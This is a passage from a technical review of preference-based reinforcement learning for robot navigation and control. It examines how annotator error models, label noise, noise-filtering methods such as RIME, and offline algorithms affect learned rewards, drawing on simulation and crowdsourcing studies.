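Researchers tested the regret and partial-return models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared routes for a delivery van on a grid. Everyone had been taught the same rewards in dollars, so differences in taste should have played little part. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. The regret model typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 0.57, and the partial-return model about 0.54. Regret therefore describes people better, but neither model predicts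 individual answers well.

The wrong model, partial return, did little damage when there were enough labels. With about 180 or more preferences per training set, both it and the regret model always produced near-optimal routes. With fewer, the regret model succeeded more often. This comparison somewhat favours partial return, because Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of pairs specifically to help it. Without that batch, the partial return model produced a policy that did worse than moving at random.

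The way researchers phrase the question can change what people compare. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues asked one group which path had better immediate outcomes, another which path reflected better decision-making, and a control group which path they preferred. Each group had nine people, all of whom had learned the same rewards. The question about outcomes moved answers slightly but measurably towards partial return. The question about decisions moved them towards regret, but chance could explain the shift. Training people to calculate either quantity had a clearer effect. Groups with the same goals for the robot can evidently give different labels, so some of what looks like subjectivity may come from the wording of the task.

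### Mistaking good decisions for reward

A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), shows that if people judge by regret, a standard fit learns an approximation of the *optimal advantage*. The optimal advantage is zero for the best action in each situation and negative for every worse one. Using the approximation as a reward is mostly harmless. If it is exact, the best policy stays the same, and the robot may learn faster because each step's score already reflects its long-term consequences.

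Problems arise when the best action's score is not exactly zero. Comparisons between segments of equal length do not determine the overall level of the scores, as the earlier discussion of SPLC's timeouts explained. Knox and colleagues looked at loops, which are stretches of behaviour that return the robot to where it started. If any loop has a positive total score, a robot that does not discount future rewards can repeat it for ever and never finish the task. If all loops have negative totals, the robot will try to end the task, even when it would do better to continue.

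They did 1,080 training runs on simulated regret-based labels across 90 small grid worlds. In each run they compared using the fitted function as a reward with simply choosing the highest-scoring action at every step. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better. The error was uncommon, but when it occurred, the policy wrongly sought or avoided the end of the task.

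Researchers can partly fix this by including segments that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of zero for every step after the end. This gives the scores a fixed reference point. In the grid worlds, it moved the best action's score closer to zero, but not all the way.

### How wrong can the model of the judge be?

People depart from the standard model in many other ways, and a reward model cannot allow for all of them. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, simulated several kinds of irrationality and compared their effects with the effect of ignoring them. Treating a person as merely noisy when she was irrational in some other way made the inferred reward much worse than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person looked only a few steps ahead, so she headed for a nearby reward without noticing a distant one. An algorithm that assumed she could see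 both concluded that the nearby reward was worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that a small error in the assumed model of human behaviour can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, they constructed a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The construction is contrived, since it changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data.

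Under a further condition, they obtained a much more reassuring bound:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

Here θ* denotes the true reward's parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. *D* measures how much the person's real behaviour differs from the assumed behaviour, averaged over the situations she encounters. The constant *c* is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to the reward. Halving *D* halves the bound on the squared error, which reduces the bound on the error by about 30 percent. The condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that an action that becomes less likely as a reward parameter rises cannot become more likely again as the parameter rises further.

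Simulations in grid worlds and a lunar-landing game agreed with the bound, as did a test with ten human players. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad, but the estimate of the pad's position became steadily more accurate as the assumed model came closer to their real behaviour.

All of this work concerned demonstrations, in which people perform the task themselves. A Bradley-Terry fit is similarly well-behaved when the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, but not when a neural network computes the reward. The bound therefore does not directly apply to the rewards used in SPLC. A small average error can also still cause harm in navigation. If annotators depart from the model only in the rare segments with a near miss, *D* stays small even though the reward is wrong in the segments that matter most.

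### Judges who fear rare collisions

One plausible departure involves risk. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, simulated annotators who follow cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people choose under uncertainty. Such annotators feel losses more strongly than gains and give too much weight to unlikely events. A gain of size *x*, measured from some reference point, feels like $x^{\alpha}$ to them, while a loss of the same size feels like λ times $x^{\eta}$. They treat a probability *p* as if it were

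$$w(p) = e^{-(-\ln p)^{\gamma}}$$

The more risk-sensitive of their two profiles has λ = 3 and γ = 0.5. Consider a 2 percent chance of a collision with a loss of 1, leaving aside the other outcomes. Multiplying loss by probability gives an expected loss of 0.02. The simulated annotator weights the 2 percent as about 14 percent and triples the loss, which gives about 0.41. A reward model based on simple multiplication would need a collision loss of about 21 to fit that value. The annotator's loss for a certain collision is only 3, so the fitted reward would exaggerate it by a factor of seven.

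In the simulation, a robot chose among seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left, in corridors, doorways and other settings with pedestrians. The researchers ran each action 50 times to find its possible outcomes. They fitted two kinds of reward model to the simulated preferences, one that assumed annotators simply average over the outcomes and one that also estimated their attitude to risk. When the annotators were risk-sensitive, the model that estimated risk attitude led to better choices in new scenes, and it kept this advantage as labels accumulated. When the annotators did simply average, the simpler model did better because it had fewer quantities to estimate.

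Tung and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and leave tests with real people to future work. Their annotators also compared whole ranges of possible outcomes, while annotators in most studies see one recording of each segment. Someone watching a robot pass safely at 30 centimetres can overweight a possible collision only if she imagines one. If she does, she may penalise close passes much more than their danger justifies.

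### Would ratings be less biased?

Researchers could ask for scores instead of comparisons. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared the two mathematically in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*. In a contextual bandit, the robot makes one decision per situation, and that decision doesn't affect what happens next. Their analysis assumed a fixed dataset, a finite number of situations and actions, and a bias that distorts scores but on average keeps them in the right order.

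Their main example is an annotator whose average score is the square of the true reward. She rates options worth 0.2 and 0.1 at 0.04 and 0.01 on average, which makes them harder to tell apart. When the data cover every action evenly, the gap between the learned policy and the best one shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/4}$ for *n* ratings, so halving it can take sixteen times as much data. With comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the guaranteed bound on the gap shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the bound takes four times as much data.

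That comparison assumes that the ratings are biased but the preferences are not. When Ji and colleagues applied the same distortion to both, the preferences' advantage disappeared. In a case with two actions, ratings needed fewer samples than preferences unless the ratings were very noisy. Preferences are therefore better only to the extent that people are less biased when they compare than when they rate, which is a question for experiments. The theorems also assume that bias always preserves the correct order, so they do not cover annotators who give closeness a penalty of 3 when it should be 1. Such annotators would mislead the robot whether they rate or compare.

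### A hypothesis about the over-cautious robot

Several of these mechanisms could make a robot too timid, though nobody has shown that any of them caused the timeouts in SPLC. The simplest candidate is an excessive penalty for closeness. If standing still scores 0 and passing through a gap scores 2 − *c*, where *c* is the penalty, the robot waits whenever *c* exceeds 2. The penalty could be too large because all the annotators share a preference for distance, because a cautious group supplied most of the labels, or because annotators feared collisions that did not happen. In a simulated crowd that never thins out, a robot waiting for a clear path might wait until time runs out.

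A reward whose overall level is too high could have the same effect even if the annotators made no mistakes. Random label flips are a less likely cause, because they shrink the large penalty for a near miss more than the small penalty for a delay, which should make the robot bolder.

None of these explanations is probably enough on its own, because SPLC's timeouts depended so much on the learning algorithm. Testing the robot with pedestrians as far from its path as the recordings allow would help to separate the two main candidates. A large penalty for closeness has little effect when nobody is near, so if the robot still dawdled, that would suggest the problem was the level of the reward or the algorithm. If it drove straight to its goal, that would suggest the problem was the annotators' dislike of close passes.

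## Experiments that corrupt labels or rewards on purpose

Nobody knows exactly which reward SPLC's annotators had in mind, so nobody can measure how far the learned reward differs from it. In simulations, researchers avoid this problem by choosing the reward themselves. They write a program that labels pairs of segments according to that reward, add errors of a chosen kind and train the robot again. If only the errors change, they must have caused any lasting drop in performance.

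Most of these experiments involve no crowdworkers. They use two standard collections of simulated tasks, Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite. In Meta-World, a robot arm presses buttons or opens doors, and researchers usually report its success rate. In the DeepMind Control Suite, simulated bodies walk and run, and researchers report the return, which is the total true reward collected in an episode and can reach about 1,000.

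### Five simulated flaws

*B-Pref* set the pattern in 2021. Its scripted labeller prefers segment A to segment B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta G_A}}{e^{\beta G_A} + e^{\beta G_B}}, \qquad G_A = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

where *r* is the true reward and *H* is the number of steps in the segment. The benchmark adds one flaw at a time:

- **Randomness.** With a very large β, the program always picks the segment with the higher total. With β = 0, it tosses a coin.
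- **Short-sightedness.** When γ is below 1, early steps count for less. At γ = 0.9, a near miss 30 steps before the end carries about 4 percent of the weight it would have in the last step.
- **Mistakes.** The program reverses a fixed share of labels, whatever the segments contain.
- **Skipped pairs.** The program gives no label if the segments earn too little reward to be worth comparing.
- **Ties.** It answers (0.5, 0.5) if the totals are nearly equal.

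The benchmark mainly tested PEBBLE, which lets the robot explore before anyone labels anything and rescores all the robot's past experience whenever the reward model changes. Skipping pairs or marking them as ties did not hurt performance, and on a hard four-legged walking task it worked better than labelling every pair perfectly. Wrong labels, whether random or caused by mistakes, often led to poor performance.

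The damage from wrong labels varies a good deal by task, although later papers often cite the benchmark for the finding that 10 percent wrong labels can badly degrade a robot's performance. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained PEBBLE to press a button. Its average success rate was 100 percent with perfect labels, 93 percent with 10 percent of the labels reversed, and 22 percent with 30 percent reversed. On a two-legged walking task, its return was 877, 749 and 431 respectively. The robots with 30 percent errors did worse even though they had twice as many labels as those with 10 percent.

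Short-sightedness did much less damage in the same study. It lowered PEBBLE's walking return from 877 to 763 and made almost no difference to button pressing. A walking gait looks similar at the start and end of a clip, so a labeller who forgets the start loses little. Short-sightedness could do more damage when labelling a clip of a robot crossing a lobby, where the one moment that matters may come early.

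### Filtering out labels that look wrong

Cheng and colleagues' method, RIME, tries to find and discard the wrong labels. Neural networks tend to learn the general pattern in their data before they memorise the exceptions, so RIME treats a label as suspect if it contradicts what the reward model has learned so far.

RIME measures the contradiction as −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded answer. If *q* is 0.8, the score is 0.22. If *q* is 0.1, it is 2.30. The method then handles each label in one of three ways:

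1. It trains on labels that score below a threshold. The threshold starts loose, because early predictions are unreliable, and tightens over time.
2. It reverses labels that score above 6.9, which means that the model gave the recorded answer a chance of less than one in a thousand.
3. It ignores everything in between.

This kind of filter needs a sensible reward model from the start, or it will throw out good labels. RIME therefore trains the reward model during the exploration phase to predict the bonus the robot receives for reaching unfamiliar states. The table shows average success rates over five training runs with 30 percent of labels reversed at random.

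| Method | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---:|---:|
| PEBBLE, no correction | 22.0% | 8.6% |
| PEBBLE with softened labels | 27.8% | 4.2% |
| PEBBLE without the worst-fitting labels | 74.1% | 37.6% |
| RIME | 80.0% | 58.5% |

Filtering clearly helps here. It is less certain that RIME outperforms the simpler rule of dropping the worst-fitting labels, because RIME's success rate on the hammering task had a standard deviation of 42 percentage points across the five runs.

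RIME also needs many labels. With 10,000 labels for the button task, its success rate was 99.9 percent at an error rate of 10 percent, 92.2 percent at 20 percent and 38.8 percent at 30 percent. It needed 20,000 labels to reach the 80.0 percent in the table at the 30 percent error rate. The hammering result required 80,000 labels, and with 20,000 RIME succeeded in only 1.8 percent of runs. SPLC's reward models had 2,000 pairs, but the task and training method were different.

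Cheng and colleagues also tested the filter on labels from people. Five students with no background in robotics gave 100 labels for a simulated one-legged robot, knowing only that it should learn to do backflips. Nearly 40 percent of their labels contradicted a handcrafted reward written by experts. The robot trained with RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed the one trained with PEBBLE. The contradicting labels were not necessarily wrong, since the students may have had their own idea of a good backflip.

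*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) uses three reward models that filter labels for one another. Each model selects the 60 percent of pairs in a batch that it fits best, and the next model trains on them, so a model's own errors don't determine which labels it learns from. The method also starts with one to three expert demonstrations. With 40 percent of labels reversed, it reached success rates of about 80 percent. Some of this robustness comes from relying less on the labels, because the demonstrations contain no label errors and at first make up half of the data in each training batch.

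SPLC's corruption-robust baseline uses a technique by Heo and colleagues that keeps all the labelled pairs and blends them. A blend of 70 percent of a pair labelled (1, 0) and 30 percent of a pair labelled (0, 1) gets the label (0.7, 0.3). If the second label was a mistake, it now has only 30 percent of its original weight, and the network has no exact example to memorise. But blending weakens correct labels just as much and leaves the share of errors unchanged, so it should protect against scattered mistakes but not against mistakes that all favour the same behaviour.

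Softening labels is probably not enough on its own, even against scattered mistakes. B-Pref and Cheng et al. both tested replacing all-or-nothing labels with slightly less extreme ones, and it hardly helped. That makes it a little less likely that softer labels alone explain why the corruption-robust baseline did so much better than the plain human-labelled reward under TD3+BC.

### A hundred careless annotators with the same goal

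Real datasets mix labels from people who are careless in different ways. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, simulated this with 100 scripted annotators per task. Each annotator had a random combination of the flaws defined in B-Pref: one of three levels of randomness, a γ between 0.8 and 1, a mistake rate between 0 and 20 percent, and a threshold for calling ties. A randomly chosen annotator labelled each pair.

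PEBBLE's return on the two-legged walking task fell from about 1,000 with a perfect labeller to about 500 with an imperfect one. On the four-legged task, PEBBLE failed to learn a workable gait with the imperfect labeller.

Xue and colleagues limit how much the reward model can react to details of its input. The model first converts each state and action into a probability distribution over a small set of hidden variables, then computes a reward from that distribution. A penalty pulls every distribution towards the same standard bell curve. Only consistent evidence from many labels can outweigh this pull, so a few odd labels have little effect. On a running task, raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 10 to 100 increased the return from around 200 to 400 to nearly 600.

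The method also combines several reward models, giving more weight to those that have moved further from the standard curve for a given input. If three models have moved by 2, 1 and 1, their weights are proportional to $e^2$, $e^1$ and $e^1$, or 58, 21 and 21 percent. The two steps together brought performance on two-legged walking, button pressing and hammering nearly back to the level reached with a perfect labeller. Cheng and colleagues note that this took about 100 times as many labels as their own experiments.

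All 100 annotators judged by the same true reward and differed only in how carefully they applied it. The experiment shows that these differences in care can ruin a policy and that a better fit can repair it, but it does not test annotator subjectivity.

### Errors that depend on the segments

The filters described so far were tested on mistakes that were equally likely on every pair or varied only with the annotator, but people probably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Li, Kethireddy and Das tested RIME against errors that depend on what the segments contain, using three walking and running tasks and three robot-arm tasks. They made 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of the labels wrong and ran each combination five times.

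| Type of error | Pairs that get wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Uniform | Any pair, at random |
| Distance | Segments with similar states and actions |
| VAE | Segments that look similar after a neural network has compressed them |
| Magnitude | Pairs that differ in how large certain movements or forces are |
| Uncertainty | Pairs to which the current reward model gives nearly equal totals |
| Adversarial | Pairs on which RIME is least likely to notice a wrong label |
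| Hybrid | Pairs chosen by a weighted mix of uncertainty and distance, VAE or magnitude |

With 10 percent wrong labels, the smallest error rate, RIME's average return was lower under feature-dependent errors than under uniform errors in 35 of 39 comparisons across the six tasks. It was lower in 21 of 39 at 20 percent, 31 at 30 percent and 27 at 40 percent. At high error rates any kind of noise can stop the robot from learning, which leaves less room for the two kinds of error to differ in effect.

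Many of the individual differences are small compared with the spread between runs, but some are very large. In HalfCheetah, a task in which a two-legged body must run fast, RIME's return was 309 with 40 percent uniform errors and 2 when the same share of errors fell on the most uncertain pairs.

Other kinds of structured error did less harm than uniform random errors. On the button task, with 40 percent wrong labels, RIME's return was 2,907 under magnitude errors and 1,238 under uniform errors. Li, Kethireddy and Das suggest that RIME can easily learn to recognise errors that all involve unusually large forces. Even the adversarial errors, which were designed to get past RIME, did less harm than uniform ones at every error rate on the two-legged walking task. Knowing that errors follow a pattern is therefore not enough to predict whether they will do more harm than uniform ones.

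### When correcting labels makes things worse

The same study compared RIME with PEBBLE, the method RIME builds on, which has no means of handling wrong labels. The table gives average returns on HalfCheetah.

| Type of error | Method | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Uniform | RIME | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Uniform | PEBBLE | 635 | 584 | 466 | 234 |
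| Uncertainty | RIME | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Uncertainty | PEBBLE | 673 | 488 | 322 | 188 |
| Distance hybrid | RIME | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |
| Distance hybrid | PEBBLE | 672 | 634 | 514 | 280 |

With uniform errors the two methods performed about equally well. When the errors fell on uncertain pairs, PEBBLE did better at every error rate.

RIME's test for wrong labels probably explains this. When the reward model gives two segments equal totals, it assigns each answer a probability of 0.5. Right and wrong labels then both score ln 2, or 0.69, so no threshold can separate them. The wrong labels pass the test and shift the model's predictions. Correct labels on similar pairs then start to look wrong, and RIME may ignore or even reverse them, whereas PEBBLE keeps them.

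HalfCheetah was RIME's worst task, however. With the feature-dependent errors that the researchers tested on both RIME and PEBBLE, RIME had the higher average return in 10 of 28 settings on HalfCheetah, 20 of 28 on the two-legged walking task and 24 of 28 on the four-legged one, or 54 of 84 overall. Li, Kethireddy and Das conclude that methods without correction can outperform RIME in most settings, but they compared RIME with the best of three alternatives each time, rather than with PEBBLE alone.

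Even where RIME stayed ahead of PEBBLE, its lead sometimes shrank sharply. On the four-legged task, RIME's return was 575 against PEBBLE's 268 with 10 percent uniform errors, but 326 against 308 with distance-hybrid errors.

The uncertainty errors are harsher than those of a confused annotator, because the simulation mislabels every one of the most uncertain pairs, while a person who guessed would get about half of them right. They more closely resemble the errors of an annotator with a firm preference that differs from the intended reward. For example, someone who always wants more clearance would contradict the intended reward on nearly every pair that trades clearance against speed, and agree with it on most others. If most annotators shared this preference, a filter could learn it as the general pattern and discard labels from the few people who judged as intended. Hosseini, Abdolali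 and colleagues, who developed TriTrust-PBRL to estimate how far to trust each annotator, also argue that filtering fails against annotators who are systematically wrong.

### Many mistakes that cost little

Li, Kethireddy and Das also had vision-language models, AI systems that interpret images, label pairs of pictures. In one task, the robot had to balance a pole on a moving cart. The smallest model got 45.8 percent of the labels wrong, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, yet a robot trained on its labels scored −201 (higher is better). A robot trained on labels with the same share of random errors scored −2,237. The model made most of its mistakes on pictures in which the pole stood at nearly the same angle, and mislabelling two nearly equal situations hardly changes the reward.

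A larger model mislabelled only 7 percent of pairs, but its mistakes did more harm than random ones. The robot scored −158 with the model's mistakes and −22 with random ones. The researchers ran the larger models only once each, so this reversal may be chance. Still, the share of wrong labels was clearly a poor predictor of how much they lowered the robot's score. The same may be true of agreement between people. Two annotators who disagree on a fifth of all pairs could train almost identical robots if they differ only when two clips are about equally good, but very different robots if they differ on attempts that narrowly fail.

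Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, found an even stronger bias in one of their labelling models, which picked the second picture in at least 80 percent of comparisons on each of four tasks. On a window-opening task, it picked the second picture 94 percent of the time and was right in 55 percent of comparisons. They put the pictures in random order, so the bias favoured no particular behaviour and acted like random noise. If they had always shown the robot's newest attempt second, the bias would have taught the reward model that newer attempts are better. A person who tends to pick the clip on the right would cause the same problem, which random ordering would also prevent.

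### A door that opens even with every label wrong

Müller and Kudenko also measured how accurate labels need to be. They replaced the AI model with a scripted labeller, fixed its accuracy at levels from 0 upwards and trained a robot arm to open a door, with 20 runs at each level. The robot generally learned faster with more accurate labels, with gains from an accuracy of 0.6 upwards. It tended to start more slowly than a robot without labels when accuracy was below 0.5, but it eventually learned to open the door even when every label was wrong.

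It could do so because the labels never determined what counted as success. The robot received a true reward once the door was open, and the learned preferences only supplied hints along the way. For each step from state *s* to state *s'*, the hint was

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where Φ is a score learned from the labels and γ slightly discounts later rewards. Over a whole run, each Φ that one step adds is subtracted again by the next. If Φ is zero at the end, the hints sum to −Φ of the starting state, whatever the robot did in between. Misleading hints can therefore waste the robot's time but cannot change which policy is best.

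When the researchers added an ordinary learned reward, without this cancellation, to the true one, labelling errors sometimes led the robot to settle on a worse policy. How much annotator error a robot can tolerate therefore depends on what else it is learning from. A separate reward for reaching the goal probably protected the success rate in the headset study in much the same way, but SPLC had no such reward alongside its human-labelled one.

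### Good policies from wrong rewards

Offline learning is protected against wrong rewards in a different way. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 policies on fixed recordings, many with deliberately wrong rewards. They replaced the true reward at every step with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or its negative.

One task was Hopper, in which a one-legged robot should move forward as fast as possible without falling. Policies trained on these wrong rewards with an offline algorithm called ATAC often hopped better than the policy that had made the recordings, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true reward.

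This happens only if the algorithm is pessimistic, meaning that it assigns very low value to situations and actions missing from the recordings, and if a robot that stays within the recordings does well. The Hopper recordings, for example, stop when the robot falls. A pessimistic algorithm has no data on what comes after a fall, so it assigns that a very low value and keeps the robot upright, whatever the reward for falling.

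Li, Misra and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_{\pi} V_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to } \pi \text{ staying within the recorded data}$$

where $\tilde r$ is the possibly wrong reward and $V_{\tilde r}(\pi)$ is the total that policy π can expect to collect from it. The wrong reward can only influence the choice among policies that stay within the data. If all of those are good, it can do little harm. If some are bad, it may well select one of them.

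The failures fit this account. HalfCheetah recordings all have the same length, so staying within them does not favour faster running, and policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than copying the recordings. On one HalfCheetah dataset that mixed mediocre and expert running, policies got worse as the reward moved further from the true one. The algorithms also depended more on a good reward when the recordings came from many different policies. More varied data give a robot more to learn from, but they also contain more bad behaviour that a wrong reward can favour.

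Other researchers had noticed part of this earlier. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports that many algorithms still performed surprisingly well on standard offline tasks when all rewards were set to zero or to the dataset's average, especially on recordings of experts. Performance dropped sharply in a maze where the robot had to travel to randomly placed goals. Robots that cross a crowd to reach a goal seem closer to the maze than to Hopper, although their recordings may share some of Hopper's advantages.

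For SPLC, the recordings offer only partial protection. Nearly a quarter of the recorded runs ended in a collision, so a robot can stay within the data and still hit people. The protection also depends on how the software treats the end of a run. If a recording breaks off at a collision, a pessimistic algorithm should avoid whatever led there. But if the software marks the collision as the end of the task, the algorithm assigns zero value to everything afterwards, and only the reward can discourage the crash. Li, Misra and colleagues removed such end markers from the Hopper data when they trained on wrong rewards.

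### Why the algorithm matters so much

Suppose in some situation the recorded robot went around a pedestrian 80 percent of the time and waited 20 percent. A flawed reward model scores waiting 0.5 higher than going around, although going around is better.

In its imitation step, IQL multiplies the weight of each recorded action by *e* raised to its estimated advantage times a setting *k*. With *k* = 1, waiting gains a factor of $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, and its share rises from 20 to

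$$\frac{0.2 \times 1.65}{0.2 \times 1.65 + 0.8} \approx 29 \text{ percent}$$

With *k* = 3, the share would be 53 percent. A policy that always took the action with the highest estimated value would wait every time. The same reward error can therefore change behaviour slightly or completely, depending on how strongly the algorithm keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

An algorithm that weights recorded actions by their advantage copies the data when all rewards are zero, because no action has an advantage and the weights are equal. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), an earlier version of the work on benchmarks, makes this point about a related algorithm of the same kind.

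CQL's penalty on untried actions gives little protection here because waiting and going around are both common in the recordings, so the flawed reward can determine which one the robot chooses. TD3+BC's squared penalty for driving slightly too slowly is almost zero at any single step, but over a whole run, driving this slowly can leave the robot far behind, in situations the recordings cover poorly.

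Li, Misra and colleagues tested IQL and CQL with wrong rewards. IQL was more robust, while CQL failed almost completely on a two-legged walking task. They did not test TD3+BC. The two methods rank the same way in SPLC, where success rates varied across the four rewards by 2.4 points under IQL and by 59 points under CQL.

In SPLC, the human-labelled reward reached 93.2 percent under IQL and 62.2 percent under TD3+BC, but both results are weak evidence of label quality. IQL tolerates flawed rewards relatively well, so the labels may not have been good. They may not have been very bad either, because under TD3+BC a modest flaw could have grown into long delays.

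Li, Misra and colleagues recommend a control that would help here: training each algorithm on the three wrong rewards as well. They use the results to estimate how favourable the recordings are:

$$\text{data bias} = \frac{J^*}{J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}},\, J_{\text{random}},\, J_{\text{negative}})}$$

$J^*$ is the best achievable score, and the other three are the scores with each wrong reward. If the best possible success rate is 100 percent and the worst of the three is 80, the result is 5, which means success depends mostly on the recordings. If the worst is 20, the result is 1.25, and the reward matters a great deal. Running this test on SPLC would take nine more policies, three for each algorithm. If TD3+BC reached about 76 percent with a reward of zero, the human-labelled reward would have been worse than no reward. If it reached only 60, the timeouts would point more to a problem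 with TD3+BC than with the annotators.

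## Real annotators against scripted labellers

The simulated annotators in the last section were programs with flaws that researchers had chosen. To compare real people with a scripted labeller, researchers can train the same simulated robot twice, once on people's labels and once on labels from a flawless script that always prefers the segment with the higher known reward. Christiano and colleagues made the first well-known comparison in 2017, and the outcome depended on the task. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) note in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* that the earlier study did not examine why, and they ran a much more detailed comparison.

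### Fifty votes on every pair

The simulated two-legged robot had to learn to stand, walk or run. It explored for 10,000 steps without labels and then went through ten rounds of feedback, 20,000 steps apart. In each round a crowd judged 200 pairs of segments, and the reward model used 100 of them. After the last round, at step 190,000, the policy trained for another 310,000 steps with no new labels.

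The crowd consisted of 2,033 people in 46 countries, who gave about 280,000 judgements. Participants read a description of the task, then chose the better of two examples, called them equal, or said they could not tell. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became its label. The researchers discarded a pair if the majority could not tell.

They trained a second robot on scripted labels and a third directly on the true reward, the formula behind the scripted labels. Each robot had ten training runs with different random seeds. The third robot served as the reference for scoring the other two:

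$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\text{true reward earned by the robot trained on labels}}{\text{true reward earned by the reference robot}}$$

Each term compares the two robots at the same stage of training, so a score of 1 means that one learned the task as well from the labels as the other did from the true reward.

### Ahead after one round, behind after ten

| Stage | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
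|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One round only | Human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| One round only | Scripted | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Ten rounds, up to the last | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Ten rounds, up to the last | Scripted | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Ten rounds, after the last | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Ten rounds, after the last | Scripted | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The first two rows come from a separate test where the robot trained for 20,000 steps on the first round of labels. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because the crowd and the program labelled the same pairs. Human labels gave better results on all three tasks. However, the reference robot had also trained for only 20,000 steps, so the walking score of 0.87 is 87 percent of a performance that was probably still clumsy.

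Metcalf and colleagues think ties explain the early advantage. At that stage the body mostly flails, and people often rated two flailing segments as equal. The program records a tie only when the totals are identical, which never happened in that round, so it ranked every pair, however small the difference.

The comparison is less controlled from the second round onwards, because the next pairs came from each robot's own behaviour. The two kinds of label still led to almost the same scores until the last round. The robot trained on scripted labels then kept improving at standing, to 0.96, while the one trained on human labels stayed near 0.6. The gap was smaller for walking and running.

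The timing of the labels may matter as much as the labels themselves. The reward model stopped changing at step 190,000, so the policy could then move towards behaviour that nobody had judged. Christiano and colleagues had found that collecting new labels during training stops a robot from exploiting mistakes in its reward. A few more rounds of labelling might have narrowed the gap, but Metcalf and colleagues did not try this.

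The crowd may also have taught the robots something slightly different from the task. The robot trained on human labels to walk ran instead, lifting both feet off the ground at once, and it was hard to tell whether the robot trained to run ever lifted both feet.

### Agreement rose as the robots fell behind

Across the three tasks, agreement between annotators (kappa) rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, but human labels did best at the start and worst at the end. This suggests that disagreement between annotators was not the main reason for bad rewards.

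The result shows that a robot can learn well from labels with very low agreement and lag far behind when trained on labels with moderate agreement. This doesn't mean agreement is harmful. Kappa probably rose because later pairs more often contained one clearly better attempt, and many other things changed over the same period.

By the eighth round, the crowd agreed strongly on most standing pairs, but not on most walking or running pairs. Yet the crowd's labels matched the program's least often on standing, which also had the largest final gap. People who agree with one another but not with the program share either their own standard or a mistake. For instance, they might all overlook a detail of posture that the true reward counts.

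Random mistakes are an unlikely cause, because the majority vote removes most of them. If each person independently picked the better segment only 60 percent of the time, a majority of fifty people would still be right about 90 percent of the time. At 70 percent, the majority would be right more than 99 percent of the time. Voting does not correct an error that most people share.

The vote also limits what the study can show about subjectivity, because it removes the minority's preferences from the reward model's training labels. In a dataset with one annotator per pair, all the disagreement stays in the labels. Metcalf and colleagues had fifty answers per pair, so they could have trained a robot on single annotators' answers, but they did not.

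The researchers tested whether agreement is a good guide to which labels to use. After the first round, they trained robots on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, the 100 with the least, and 100 chosen at random.

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |

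Training on the pairs with the least agreement produced the worst robot on every task, so disagreement did hurt performance. But removing the pairs people disagreed on did not reliably help. On walking, the robot trained on the pairs with the most agreement scored 0.56, barely better than the one trained on the pairs with the least agreement and far below the one trained on randomly selected pairs. One likely reason is that people agree most when the difference is obvious, and a reward model trained only on obvious differences learns little about finer ones.

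Even if SPLC's annotators had a low kappa, then, their disagreement need not have caused the robot's failures.

### The scripted labeller's own reward keeps the score

Metcalf and colleagues scored every robot with the same reward that had produced the scripted labels. By that measure, the scripted labels are always correct, and any crowd label that differs from them counts as an error. SPLC's labelling rule had a similar advantage because it resembled the test.

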